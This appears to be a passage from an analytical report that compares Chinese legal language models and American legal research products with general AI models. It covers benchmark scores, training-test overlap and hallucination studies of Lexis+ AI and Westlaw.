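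### What legal training added in 2023

LawBench allows only three comparisons between a legal model and a general model it grew out of. One of the legal models is Wisdom-Interrogatory, which its developers made from Baichuan-7B through continued pretraining and instruction tuning. These are the scores without a worked example in the prompt:

| General model → legal model | Memorising | Understanding | Applying | All 20 tasks |
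|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-7B → Wisdom-Interrogatory | 0.92 → 29.23 | 8.13 → 25.53 | 27.34 → 39.29 | 15.09 → 31.41 |
| Ziya-LLaMA-13B → ChatLaw-13B | 22.52 → 21.63 | 19.90 → 28.21 | 14.46 → 41.23 | 17.99 → 32.76 |
| LLaMA-13B → Lawyer LLaMA | 1.72 → 17.77 | 6.20 → 18.94 | 13.68 → 35.19 | 8.74 → 25.32 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 35.29 | 54.41 | 54.05 | 52.35 |

All three legal models improved by about 15 points or more, and Fei and colleagues (2023) conclude that legal tuning helps. The improvement is clear, but its size is harder to interpret.

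Lawyer LLaMA's actual base was Chinese-LLaMA, so some of the gain in the last pair belongs to that model's extra training on Chinese.

Half of ChatLaw's lead over Ziya comes from the two prison-term tasks, where ChatLaw scored 76.18 and 73.57 and Ziya scored 0.97 and 0.57. A rough guess earns a high score on these tasks, so Ziya probably failed to give a number that the scoring program could read. ChatLaw's average lead is 14.8 points over all 20 tasks, but about eight over the other 18.

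General instruction tuning also produced gains of this size, raising InternLM-7B's score from 16.27 to 34.62 and Qwen-7B's from 19.58 to 37.00. Much of Baichuan-7B's gain from legal tuning may also come from learning to follow instructions.

The legal models did much worse against the best general models. Fei and colleagues write that general models took the top six places, but in their results seven general models outscored the best legal model. GPT-4 led with 52.35, followed by ChatGPT with 42.15, and the seventh general model, Yulan-Chat-2-13B, scored 33.76. Size does not explain the gap, because Qwen-7B-Chat, which scored 37.00, was no larger than most of the legal models.

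Fuzi-Mingcha, the best legal model, averaged 33.05, and even that figure is doubtful. It scored 97.59 on a reading task where no other model reached 65, so Fei and colleagues suspect that its training data contained the test. Without that task, its average drops to about 29.7, below ChatLaw's 32.4.

LexiLaw may have had a similar advantage on a LawBench task that requires models to identify the article governing a described situation. The questions come from the LawGPT_zh project, and LexiLaw was trained partly on that project's data. It had the highest score of all 51 models, 35.78, but Chinese-Alpaca-2, a general model, scored 35.51, so the overlap may have made little difference.

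Adding a worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4's average by 1.5 points but lowered the scores of seven of the nine legal models. Fuzi-Mingcha's fell from 33.05 to 28.78. Fei and colleagues suggest that training mainly on legal instructions had weakened the models' ability to follow other instructions, which is a form of forgetting. This weakness would affect a lawyer who tries to show the model how to lay out an answer.

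### Reciting an article and knowing when it applies

Statute recitation is the LawBench task closest to factual error, and the one where some legal models clearly beat GPT-4. The model receives an article number and must produce the text. The score, ROUGE-L, depends on the longest sequence of words or characters that the answer shares with the official text. The table sets it beside two other tasks:

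| Model | Recite an article | Answer legal knowledge questions | Name the article for a set of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom-Interrogatory (legal) | 43.05 | 15.40 | 32.84 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha (legal) | 25.22 | 7.80 | 25.19 |
| LexiLaw (legal) | 16.96 | 21.00 | 13.15 |
| ChatLaw-13B (legal) | 14.85 | 28.40 | 33.28 |
| Lawyer LLaMA (legal) | 12.33 | 23.20 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat (general) | 18.54 | 34.00 | 44.62 |
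| GPT-4 (general) | 15.38 | 55.20 | 52.47 |

GPT-4 scored between 14 and 16 on recitation, as did ChatGPT, Ziya, ChatLaw and several other fluent models. Chinese statutes share many stock phrases, so an invented article in good legal style probably earns about that much. The score therefore suggests that GPT-4 could hardly recite Chinese statutes at all, although it led the table by a wide margin at finding the right article.

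Wisdom-Interrogatory's recitation score rose to 43.05 from its base model's 0.03, which instruction-following alone cannot explain. But it answered only 15% of the knowledge questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the scoring program probably could not read many of its answers. It was also much worse than GPT-4 at naming the article that applies to a set of facts. Training on statutes can teach a model the text without teaching it when the text applies, as Wei and colleagues later found with continued pretraining of Qwen3.

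The best recitation score of 2023, an overlap of 43 out of 100, was far too low for reliable quotation. A model with that score could state the wrong conditions or penalties, or omit exceptions.

### LawGPT's published scores

The LaWGPT group reports results on LawBench's eight applying tasks, and concludes that its model outperforms LLaMA 7B:

| Task | LLaMA 7B | LawGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
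| Name the article for a set of facts | 1.0 | 0.2 | 52.5 |
| Find the article for a described situation | 7.5 | 11.0 | 27.5 |
| Predict the charge | 7.0 | 15.7 | 42.0 |
| Predict the prison term, given the article number | 41.3 | 42.4 | 82.6 |
| Predict the prison term, given the article's text | 54.2 | 40.8 | 81.9 |
| Analyse a case (multiple choice) | 0.2 | 6.2 | 48.6 |
| Add up the money involved in a crime | 14.4 | 15.4 | 77.6 |
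| Answer a member of the public | 7.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| Average | 16.7 | 17.4 | 54.0 |

LawGPT's average gain over LLaMA was only 0.7 points, and it did worse on three of the eight tasks. One of the three was naming the article of law that applies to a set of facts, the core skill of a Chinese legal model. Both models got almost nothing right on that task.

LawGPT was built on Chinese-Alpaca-Plus, not LLaMA. Some or all of the 0.7 points could come from that model's extra Chinese training and instruction tuning, and legal training may even have made the model worse. LawBench did not include Chinese-Alpaca-Plus, so its results cannot isolate the effect of legal training.

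It is uncertain which LawGPT earned these scores. They match LawBench's results for version 1.1 on every task. Fei and colleagues describe that version as having only instruction tuning, whereas the LaWGPT group also reports continued pretraining on 500,000 judgments. Version 1.0, which had continued pretraining, averaged 1.51 over all 20 tasks, compared with 9.91 for version 1.1 and 9.72 for LLaMA 7B.

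Fei and colleagues infer that tuning a better base model helps more than continuing to pretrain a weak one. That may be true, but version 1.0 is poor evidence for it, because it scored zero on several tasks, which looks more like a failure to answer than a lack of legal knowledge. The two versions also have different base models.

LawGPT's gain in case analysis may also come from its training on JEC-QA, the dataset that the case analysis questions were drawn from. Even so, the model answered only 6.2% of these four-option questions correctly.

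### InternLM-Law and its training data

Fei and colleagues ended the LawBench paper by suggesting that legal developers start from a stronger base, such as Qwen-Chat or InternLM-Chat. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM-Law*, did this with the 7-billion-weight version of InternLM2-Chat, and the result beat GPT-4 by more than 15 points on average:

| LawBench task | InternLM2-7B (base) | InternLM-Law | Qwen-1.5-72B (general) | GPT-4 (general) |
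|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recite an article | 13.03 | 52.84 | 29.13 | 15.38 |
| Answer legal knowledge questions | 50.20 | 74.60 | 76.40 | 55.20 |
| Name the article for a set of facts | 63.79 | 75.59 | 72.42 | 52.47 |
| Find the words that signal an event | 36.32 | 88.89 | 43.29 | 65.09 |
| Add up the money involved in a crime | 55.40 | 66.00 | 74.80 | 77.60 |
| All 20 tasks | 45.80 | 67.71 | 55.85 | 52.35 |

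Fei and colleagues (2024) attribute the failure of earlier legal models partly to the general models they were built on. Many used early ones, such as the first LLaMA, that newer general models had overtaken. Their developers had also concentrated on legal advice, so the models struggled with other tasks and often did not follow instructions. In a test on 20 judgments of more than 20,000 characters each, three of the earlier models (Lawyer LLaMA, ChatLaw and Fuzi-Mingcha) could not take the full text as input, while InternLM-Law found the requested information with an F1 score of 84.73%.

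The group therefore mixed general instruction data with the legal data, which protected the model's other abilities. The base model scored 63.03 on CMMLU, a Chinese test covering many subjects. Tuning on legal data alone cut that to 44.29, but adding one general sample for every five legal ones kept it at 60.79. The LawBench average rose slightly, from 67.32 to 68.13.

The comparison with the base is sound because the group started from InternLM2-Chat, but the training and testing overlap. The first stage of training used 1.04 million legal samples, of which 400,000 were practice for LawBench's 20 tasks, with 20,000 for each task. These samples came from the same sources as the test and included training data that LawBench's developers had provided.

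The model had therefore trained on thousands of examples of every format, which GPT-4 had not, though this does not mean that it saw the test questions. The largest gains fit this explanation. The model's score more than doubled on finding the words that signal an event, a labelling task with its own conventions, but rose by only four points on answering members of the public. It remained behind GPT-4 on adding up the money in a crime, which depends more on arithmetic than on legal conventions.

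The overlap is less of a problem for recitation. The test covers a fixed public text, and training a model on that text teaches it what users need. Fei and colleagues turned 100,000 entries from the national database of laws into questions and answers for this training. A second round of tuning on 20,000 selected samples, half of them laws and regulations, raised the average score on the two memorising tasks from 55.73 to 63.72 but lowered the understanding and applying scores by one or two points.

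That second round had a much larger effect on free-text answers. The group compared answers to 100 open legal questions with GPT-4's, using GPT-4 itself as the judge. After the first round, the model had its highest LawBench average but beat GPT-4 in only 7.5% of comparisons. After the second round, it won 46.7% overall, with 87.5% on legal consultation but only 20% on legal reasoning. ChatLaw and Lawyer LLaMA never beat GPT-4. These results suggest that LawBench scores are a poor guide to the quality of a model's advice, although a judge that compares whole answers may favour fuller answers over legally correct ones.

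### A new legal model against the general models of 2025

The most favourable results for a legal model come from ChJGBench, which consists of real criminal, civil and administrative cases. For these cases, a model cites the applicable provisions, identifies the issues in dispute, justifies the decision and predicts outcomes such as the charge, the fine or the payment owed.

Hu and colleagues (2026) compared older legal models, general models and their own, which they trained from two small general models with legal instruction tuning and reward training. The citation score is the F1 score against the provisions that the court cited:

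| Model | Average over all tasks | Citing the right provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom-Interrogatory (older legal model) | 0.373 | 0.158 |
| DISC-LawLLM-7B (older legal model) | 0.448 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.337 | 0.099 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after legal training | 0.645 | 0.437 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.641 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.680 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.708 | 0.422 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.729 | 0.540 |
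| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.747 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3-8B after legal training | 0.779 | 0.689 |

The older legal models did much worse than Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the legal models' outdated base models. The Llama results show that the base model matters a lot even when the training is identical. Legal training almost doubled Llama's average score, but only to the level Qwen3-8B reached without any, though it did make Llama better at citing provisions.

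A legal model trained from Qwen3-8B outscored every general model in the comparison, including some many times larger. It led Gemini 3 Pro by 0.045 on provisions, but Gemini was better at predicting fines, prison terms and payments.

The provision score measures agreement with the court, so GPT-5.1's 0.422 does not mean that most of its citations were false. Legal training teaches a model which articles courts usually list, which is useful for drafting a judgment, but it is unknown how much of the gap this explains.

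Hu and colleagues also tested the models' reasoning for factual correctness, which comes closer to counting errors. Given the correct answer and a reference explanation, Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each model's reasoning contained fewer factual discrepancies than DeepSeek-R1's. Qwen3-8B won 16.46% of these comparisons before legal training and 64.47% afterwards. In a check on 500 cases, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with three legally trained annotators 84% of the time.

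This result is surprising because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in the training data. A likely explanation is that it had the correct answers when it wrote those samples, which the group then filtered, but had only the facts to work from in the test.

The choice of test favours the new model. Its lead developer, Yinghao Hu, also led the work on ChJGBench, and the training questions came from judicial documents, the same kind of material as the test cases. The reward training also used the measures by which the group later scored the model. Results on benchmarks from outside the group are more mixed:

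| Model | Name the article (LawBench) | Name the charge (LawBench) | Predict the sentence (LawBench) | New York judicial ethics (LegalBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.837 | 0.596 |
| Qwen3-8B after legal training | 0.848 | 0.666 | 0.854 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.865 | 0.607 | 0.857 | 0.791 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.831 | 0.606 | 0.891 | 0.771 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.721 | 0.561 | 0.883 | 0.836 |

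The legal model beat its base on all four tasks, but it led the general models only on charges. It was 15 points behind GPT-5.1 on New York judicial ethics, for which the group used separate American training data. It did come first on another American task, reasoning about causation, with 0.964 against 0.946 for GPT-5.1. All the scores on that task are multiples of 1/55, which suggests that the test had 55 questions and the model led by one answer.

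Scores for the older models also vary with the tester. Hu and colleagues give DISC-LawLLM 0.054 for naming the article and 0.127 for naming the charge. For what appear to be the same model and tasks, the InternLM-Law paper gives 43.96 and 50.21 out of 100. Different prompts or methods of extracting the answer could cause such a gap, especially for an older model that is sensitive to format. DISC-LawLLM's low ChJGBench score may therefore understate its legal knowledge.

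### LegalOne against GPT-5

Li and colleagues compared LegalOne with eight leading general models on LexEval and JEC-QA. They left out existing legal models because, they say, these lag far behind the leading general ones. The table shows selected results in per cent, including those for Kimi-K2-thinking, a general model with about a trillion weights:

| Test | Qwen3-8B | LegalOne-8B | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-thinking |
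|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexEval: memorising law | 49.62 | 62.68 | 62.31 | 63.78 |
| LexEval: logical inference | 60.16 | 74.66 | 73.59 | 76.41 |
| LexEval: writing legal text | 60.65 | 68.95 | 72.88 | 72.38 |
| LexEval: ethics | 57.60 | 67.83 | 73.43 | 68.60 |
| LexEval: average | 60.06 | 71.19 | 71.78 | 72.81 |
| JEC-QA: knowledge questions | 48.44 | 63.19 | 60.88 | 69.49 |
| JEC-QA: case questions | 40.78 | 61.52 | 57.83 | 61.19 |

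LegalOne scored 0.37 points higher than GPT-5 on memorising law, which is effectively a tie, and Kimi-K2-thinking beat both. Legal training raised LegalOne's score 13 points above that of Qwen3's own assistant of the same size, so an 8-billion-parameter model now roughly matches much larger ones on this measure. That is valuable to a court or law firm that must run the model on its own machines. On these figures, an organisation that can use any model gains little from choosing LegalOne, since Kimi-K2-thinking scored higher on both test averages.

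The tests are again linked to the developers, as Haitao Li led both LexEval and LegalOne. For the writing tasks, the group replaced LexEval's overlap scores with grades from Qwen3-235B, which had also written some of LegalOne's training text. Qwen3-235B gave its own answers the highest mark of any model, 73.50, which may reflect a bias towards its own style. The same bias could favour LegalOne, but LegalOne did not score above GPT-5 on these tasks.

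General models have also improved quickly without legal specialisation. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 39.74 on memorising law, and GPT-5 scored 62.31. A legal model can therefore lose its lead when a new general model is released, and its developers would have to repeat the legal training on a newer base model to regain it.

Some published leads of specialised models over general models were already out of date when they appeared. InternLM-Law's 2024 comparison used GPT-4 scores from 2023, but Qwen-1.5-72B, an open-weight general model, had already overtaken GPT-4 on the same benchmark by the time of the comparison. Hu and colleagues published their ChJGBench results in 2026, but the strongest general model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from November 2025.

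## Legal research products against general chatbots

Companies that sell AI research tools to American lawyers have mostly taken a different approach from the Chinese groups. They use retrieval to connect a general model to a legal database, such as Westlaw or Lexis, and the answers link to their sources.

The legal content stays in a database that editors update, so the company can switch to a newer general model without repeating any legal training.

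Vendors reveal little about which models they use or whether they trained them on law. Westlaw's tool, AI-Assisted Research, appears to have run on GPT-4 in 2024. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), LexisNexis said it used hundreds of thousands of expert-rated answers for "model tuning", but did not name the model. Two smaller companies disclose more. According to *VLAIR*, an October 2025 study by Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems, Alexi trained its research product on case law, and Counsel Stack offers several specialised models. These short descriptions do not name the base models or specify the training data.

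### Three products and 202 questions

The vendors made strong promises about accuracy. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said in an interview that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put such claims to the test in the spring of 2024. They compared GPT-4, which answered from memory without any search, with three products:

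- Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, searches cases, statutes, regulations and legal reference books.
- AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, searches the cases, statutes and editorial notes in Westlaw.
- Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only the guides, templates and checklists that the company's own lawyers write.

The researchers registered their 202 questions before the tests, so that they could not pick the ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar examination practice papers. Another 70 concerned points on which regional courts disagreed or the law had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise; one asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can face theft charges for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels.

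People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false information. If an answer was correct, they also checked whether the cited sources supported it. For example, an answer stating that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would be correct and supported if it cited *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established this right. If it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it would be misgrounded, meaning that the source does not support the claim.

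Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but gave no sources. Another grader marked 48 of the answers again without seeing the original marks and agreed on 85.4% of them, which is good for this kind of grading.

### The error rates

The last column of the table is calculated from the others. It shows how often a product hallucinated when it gave a complete answer:

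| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI only because it gave no answer or an unsupported one to most questions. Across all questions, GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the legal products. Among complete answers, however, the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4, so GPT-4's hallucination rate among those answers must have been near 45%.

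The Westlaw result comes closest in the study to testing the effect of the database alone, because Westlaw's tool also appears to use GPT-4. Adding the database left more questions without a complete answer and did little to improve the accuracy of the complete answers. The comparison is rough because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its error rate, and Thomson Reuters may have used a different version of the model.

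Westlaw's answers were also the longest, and a longer answer is more likely to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been 350 words long, with the same error rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination. Length therefore explains a little less than half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 21% and Westlaw's 44%.

### Where the errors came from

Each product lists the documents that its search retrieved. Magesh and colleagues compared these lists with the answers to find the likely cause of each hallucination, and many had more than one. They report the causes as shares of each product's hallucinated answers. Multiplying those shares by the hallucination rates gives the approximate number of errors per 100 questions:

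| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| The source came from the wrong court, place or time | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| The model misread the sources or reasoned badly | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool made almost the same number of errors from searching and from choosing the wrong authority. Nearly all the difference between them came from how the model used the text it received. Similarly, in the Luxembourg study, systems with the same search program had very different error rates depending on the model. Improving only the database would leave most of Westlaw's errors in place.

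The examples show how hard some of these errors are to notice:

- A question concerned the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases. Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term.
- Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California decision on searching cars for identity documents, as good law. It cited *People v. Lopez*, the very case that overruled it.
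- Westlaw's answer about the online game *Second Life* stated that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property in what they created. The cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

In the last two examples, the cited case exists and the link works, so the answers meet the LexisNexis promise in its narrowest sense. But a working link to a real document confirms only that the case exists, which is the first of the five checks a citation needs. Magesh and colleagues also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it returned a real case by a different judge.

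An automatic citation check can make errors harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the program adds citations after the model has written the answer, and leaves out any that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. This would leave the false rule in the answer without the link that could have exposed it.

### The dispute over which product was tested

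The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. After publication, the company told Artificial Lawyer that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching cases and statutes and would understandably do badly at it. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark had been about AI-Assisted Research.

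Both objections were fair, but the new test did not help Thomson Reuters. The company gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, and they asked it the same questions at the end of May. It answered about twice as many accurately as Ask Practical Law AI had, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, replied in a post for Thomson Reuters that the study's results differed dramatically from the company's own. He put accuracy at about 90% in internal tests on hundreds of real research questions, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. He suggested that the study used types of question that customers rarely ask.

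Both figures may be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not present their rates as an average for everyday use. They argue that lawyers need research most where the law is disputed or changing. But Dahn's 90% comes from the seller's internal test, which outsiders cannot check.

LexisNexis also reported a much lower hallucination rate in its own data and said that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI. By June it was using the study in its marketing, quoting the finding that Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI when both gave a responsive answer (LexisNexis, 2024).

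Researchers also disagree about how much harm such errors do. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) argues that a wrong citation under a correct answer does little damage, because a lawyer who reads the case will notice it. He concedes that a wholly wrong answer is more dangerous, and that reading the cited sources does not always reveal the problem. He also writes that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors. Magesh and colleagues agree that checking is necessary, but argue that checking every statement uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

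### ChatGPT with web search

GPT-4 had no search tool in that study, so it faced a harder task than the products did. The Vals AI study avoided this problem by comparing three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT, which searches the web by default. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI.

Law firms supplied 200 questions on American law with reference answers, and Vals AI collected the products' answers in July 2025. It later dropped one question because of an error in its wording. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. At least two people graded each answer, and they scored it on three criteria:

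- Accuracy (50% of the total) measures whether the answer gets the law right.
- Authoritativeness (40%) measures whether it cites relevant and valid sources.
- Appropriateness (10%) measures whether a lawyer could pass it on to a client or colleague as it stands.

LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports accuracy scores of 81% for Counsel Stack, 80% for Alexi and ChatGPT, 79% for Midpage and 71% for the lawyers. With about 200 questions, a one-point gap between systems is too small to be meaningful. ChatGPT scored above the legal products' average on five of the ten question types and matched it on one.

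The legal products averaged 76% for their sources, against ChatGPT's 70%. One question asked for the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions and where to find them. The legal products gave the right limits, though a few cited a weaker source than the official register. ChatGPT did not attempt an answer and referred the user to the election authority's website. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that needed the latest information, because legal products often search only their own databases.

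These scores suggest that a general model with web search can match a legal product on the substance of an answer, and that the database mainly improves the citations. Alexi's research tool is the only one in the study that Vals AI describes as trained on case law, and it was as accurate as ChatGPT. Without a version of Alexi's model from before that training to compare, it is unclear whether the training helped.

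Graders gave up to three points for accuracy, including partial credit for answers that had small mistakes, so a score of 80% does not mean that 20% of answers were wrong. An answer that mixed some of the right citations with erroneous ones earned one point out of three for authoritativeness, whether the erroneous ones were invented or just irrelevant. The study therefore has no count of fabricated cases for any system.

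The Vals study's questions also made searching easier because each one named the law to search, as in "Search California primary law to answer this question". In practice a lawyer often has to work that out, and a model that picks the wrong state's law would make the kind of error that Magesh and colleagues often found. Tara Waters, a consultant on the study, said in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) that it did not test research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble.

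The choice of vendors is another weakness. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew its product, Vincent AI, before publication. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before results appear, which tends to remove poor scores. It also has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies in the study.

### Law students with and without the tools

Both studies graded what the systems wrote, whereas *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, examined the work that people produced with them. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of the University of Michigan's law school, the researchers asked 127 law students at Michigan and Minnesota to complete six realistic tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without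 AI, and the researchers randomised which tasks went with which tool.

OpenAI's o1-preview is a general model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Vincent AI combines a language model with retrieval from legal sources. Schwarcz and colleagues found that both tools significantly improved the quality of students' work, whereas studies of older models such as GPT-4 had mostly found gains in speed.

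vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) reports that Vincent AI produced far fewer hallucinations than o1-preview, and fewer even than the students who worked without AI. vLex sells Vincent AI, so its summary naturally picks the most flattering comparisons. The comparison with o1-preview fits the earlier evidence that supplied sources reduce fabrication. The comparison with students is less reliable, because each group produced at most 254 pieces of work. If both groups made only a handful of errors, a few more in the Vincent AI group would reverse the order.

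Random assignment means that the results can't be explained by better students choosing the better tool. The trial can't separate the effect of the database from that of the model, because Vincent AI and o1-preview differ in both. The students could also correct the output before handing it in, so the results reflect both the tool and the student's checking. That is closer to legal practice than a test of raw answers, although a student in an experiment may check less carefully than a lawyer who has to sign a brief.

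### What the products became in 2026

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises lawyers to read the Magesh study with caution because it seems to have tested older versions of the products. Vaquill AI's *Lexis AI vs Westlaw AI*, a comparison by a competitor, reports that LexisNexis replaced Lexis+ AI in February 2026 with Lexis+ with Protégé, which chooses among general models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Westlaw's tool now comes with CoCounsel Legal, an assistant that can do longer, multi-step research.

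A lawyer who compares Protégé with a chatbot may therefore be comparing two systems that run on the same general model. If so, the vendor's advantage has to come from its database, search and citation checks. Thomson Reuters argues this for its own product in *Beyond Chatbots*, crediting the Westlaw and Practical Law content with reducing the risk of hallucination.

No published test from 2026 appears to compare the current Westlaw or Lexis products with current general models that can search the web. The older results do not show how they compare now, because the models have improved a great deal and a chatbot can now find many court decisions online. Paid databases probably still help most by providing sources that are hard to find on the open web and by flagging cases that a later court has overruled.

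The effect of the citation checks is the least known. LexisNexis checks each citation against its own collection and leaves it unlinked if it finds no match, which should catch most invented cases. None of the three studies compared a product with its checks on and off, which only the vendor can do. A law firm could still test the effect of the database by putting 200 of its own past questions to both Protégé, set to use GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 with ordinary web search. A lawyer who does not know which system wrote each answer would then read every cited case.
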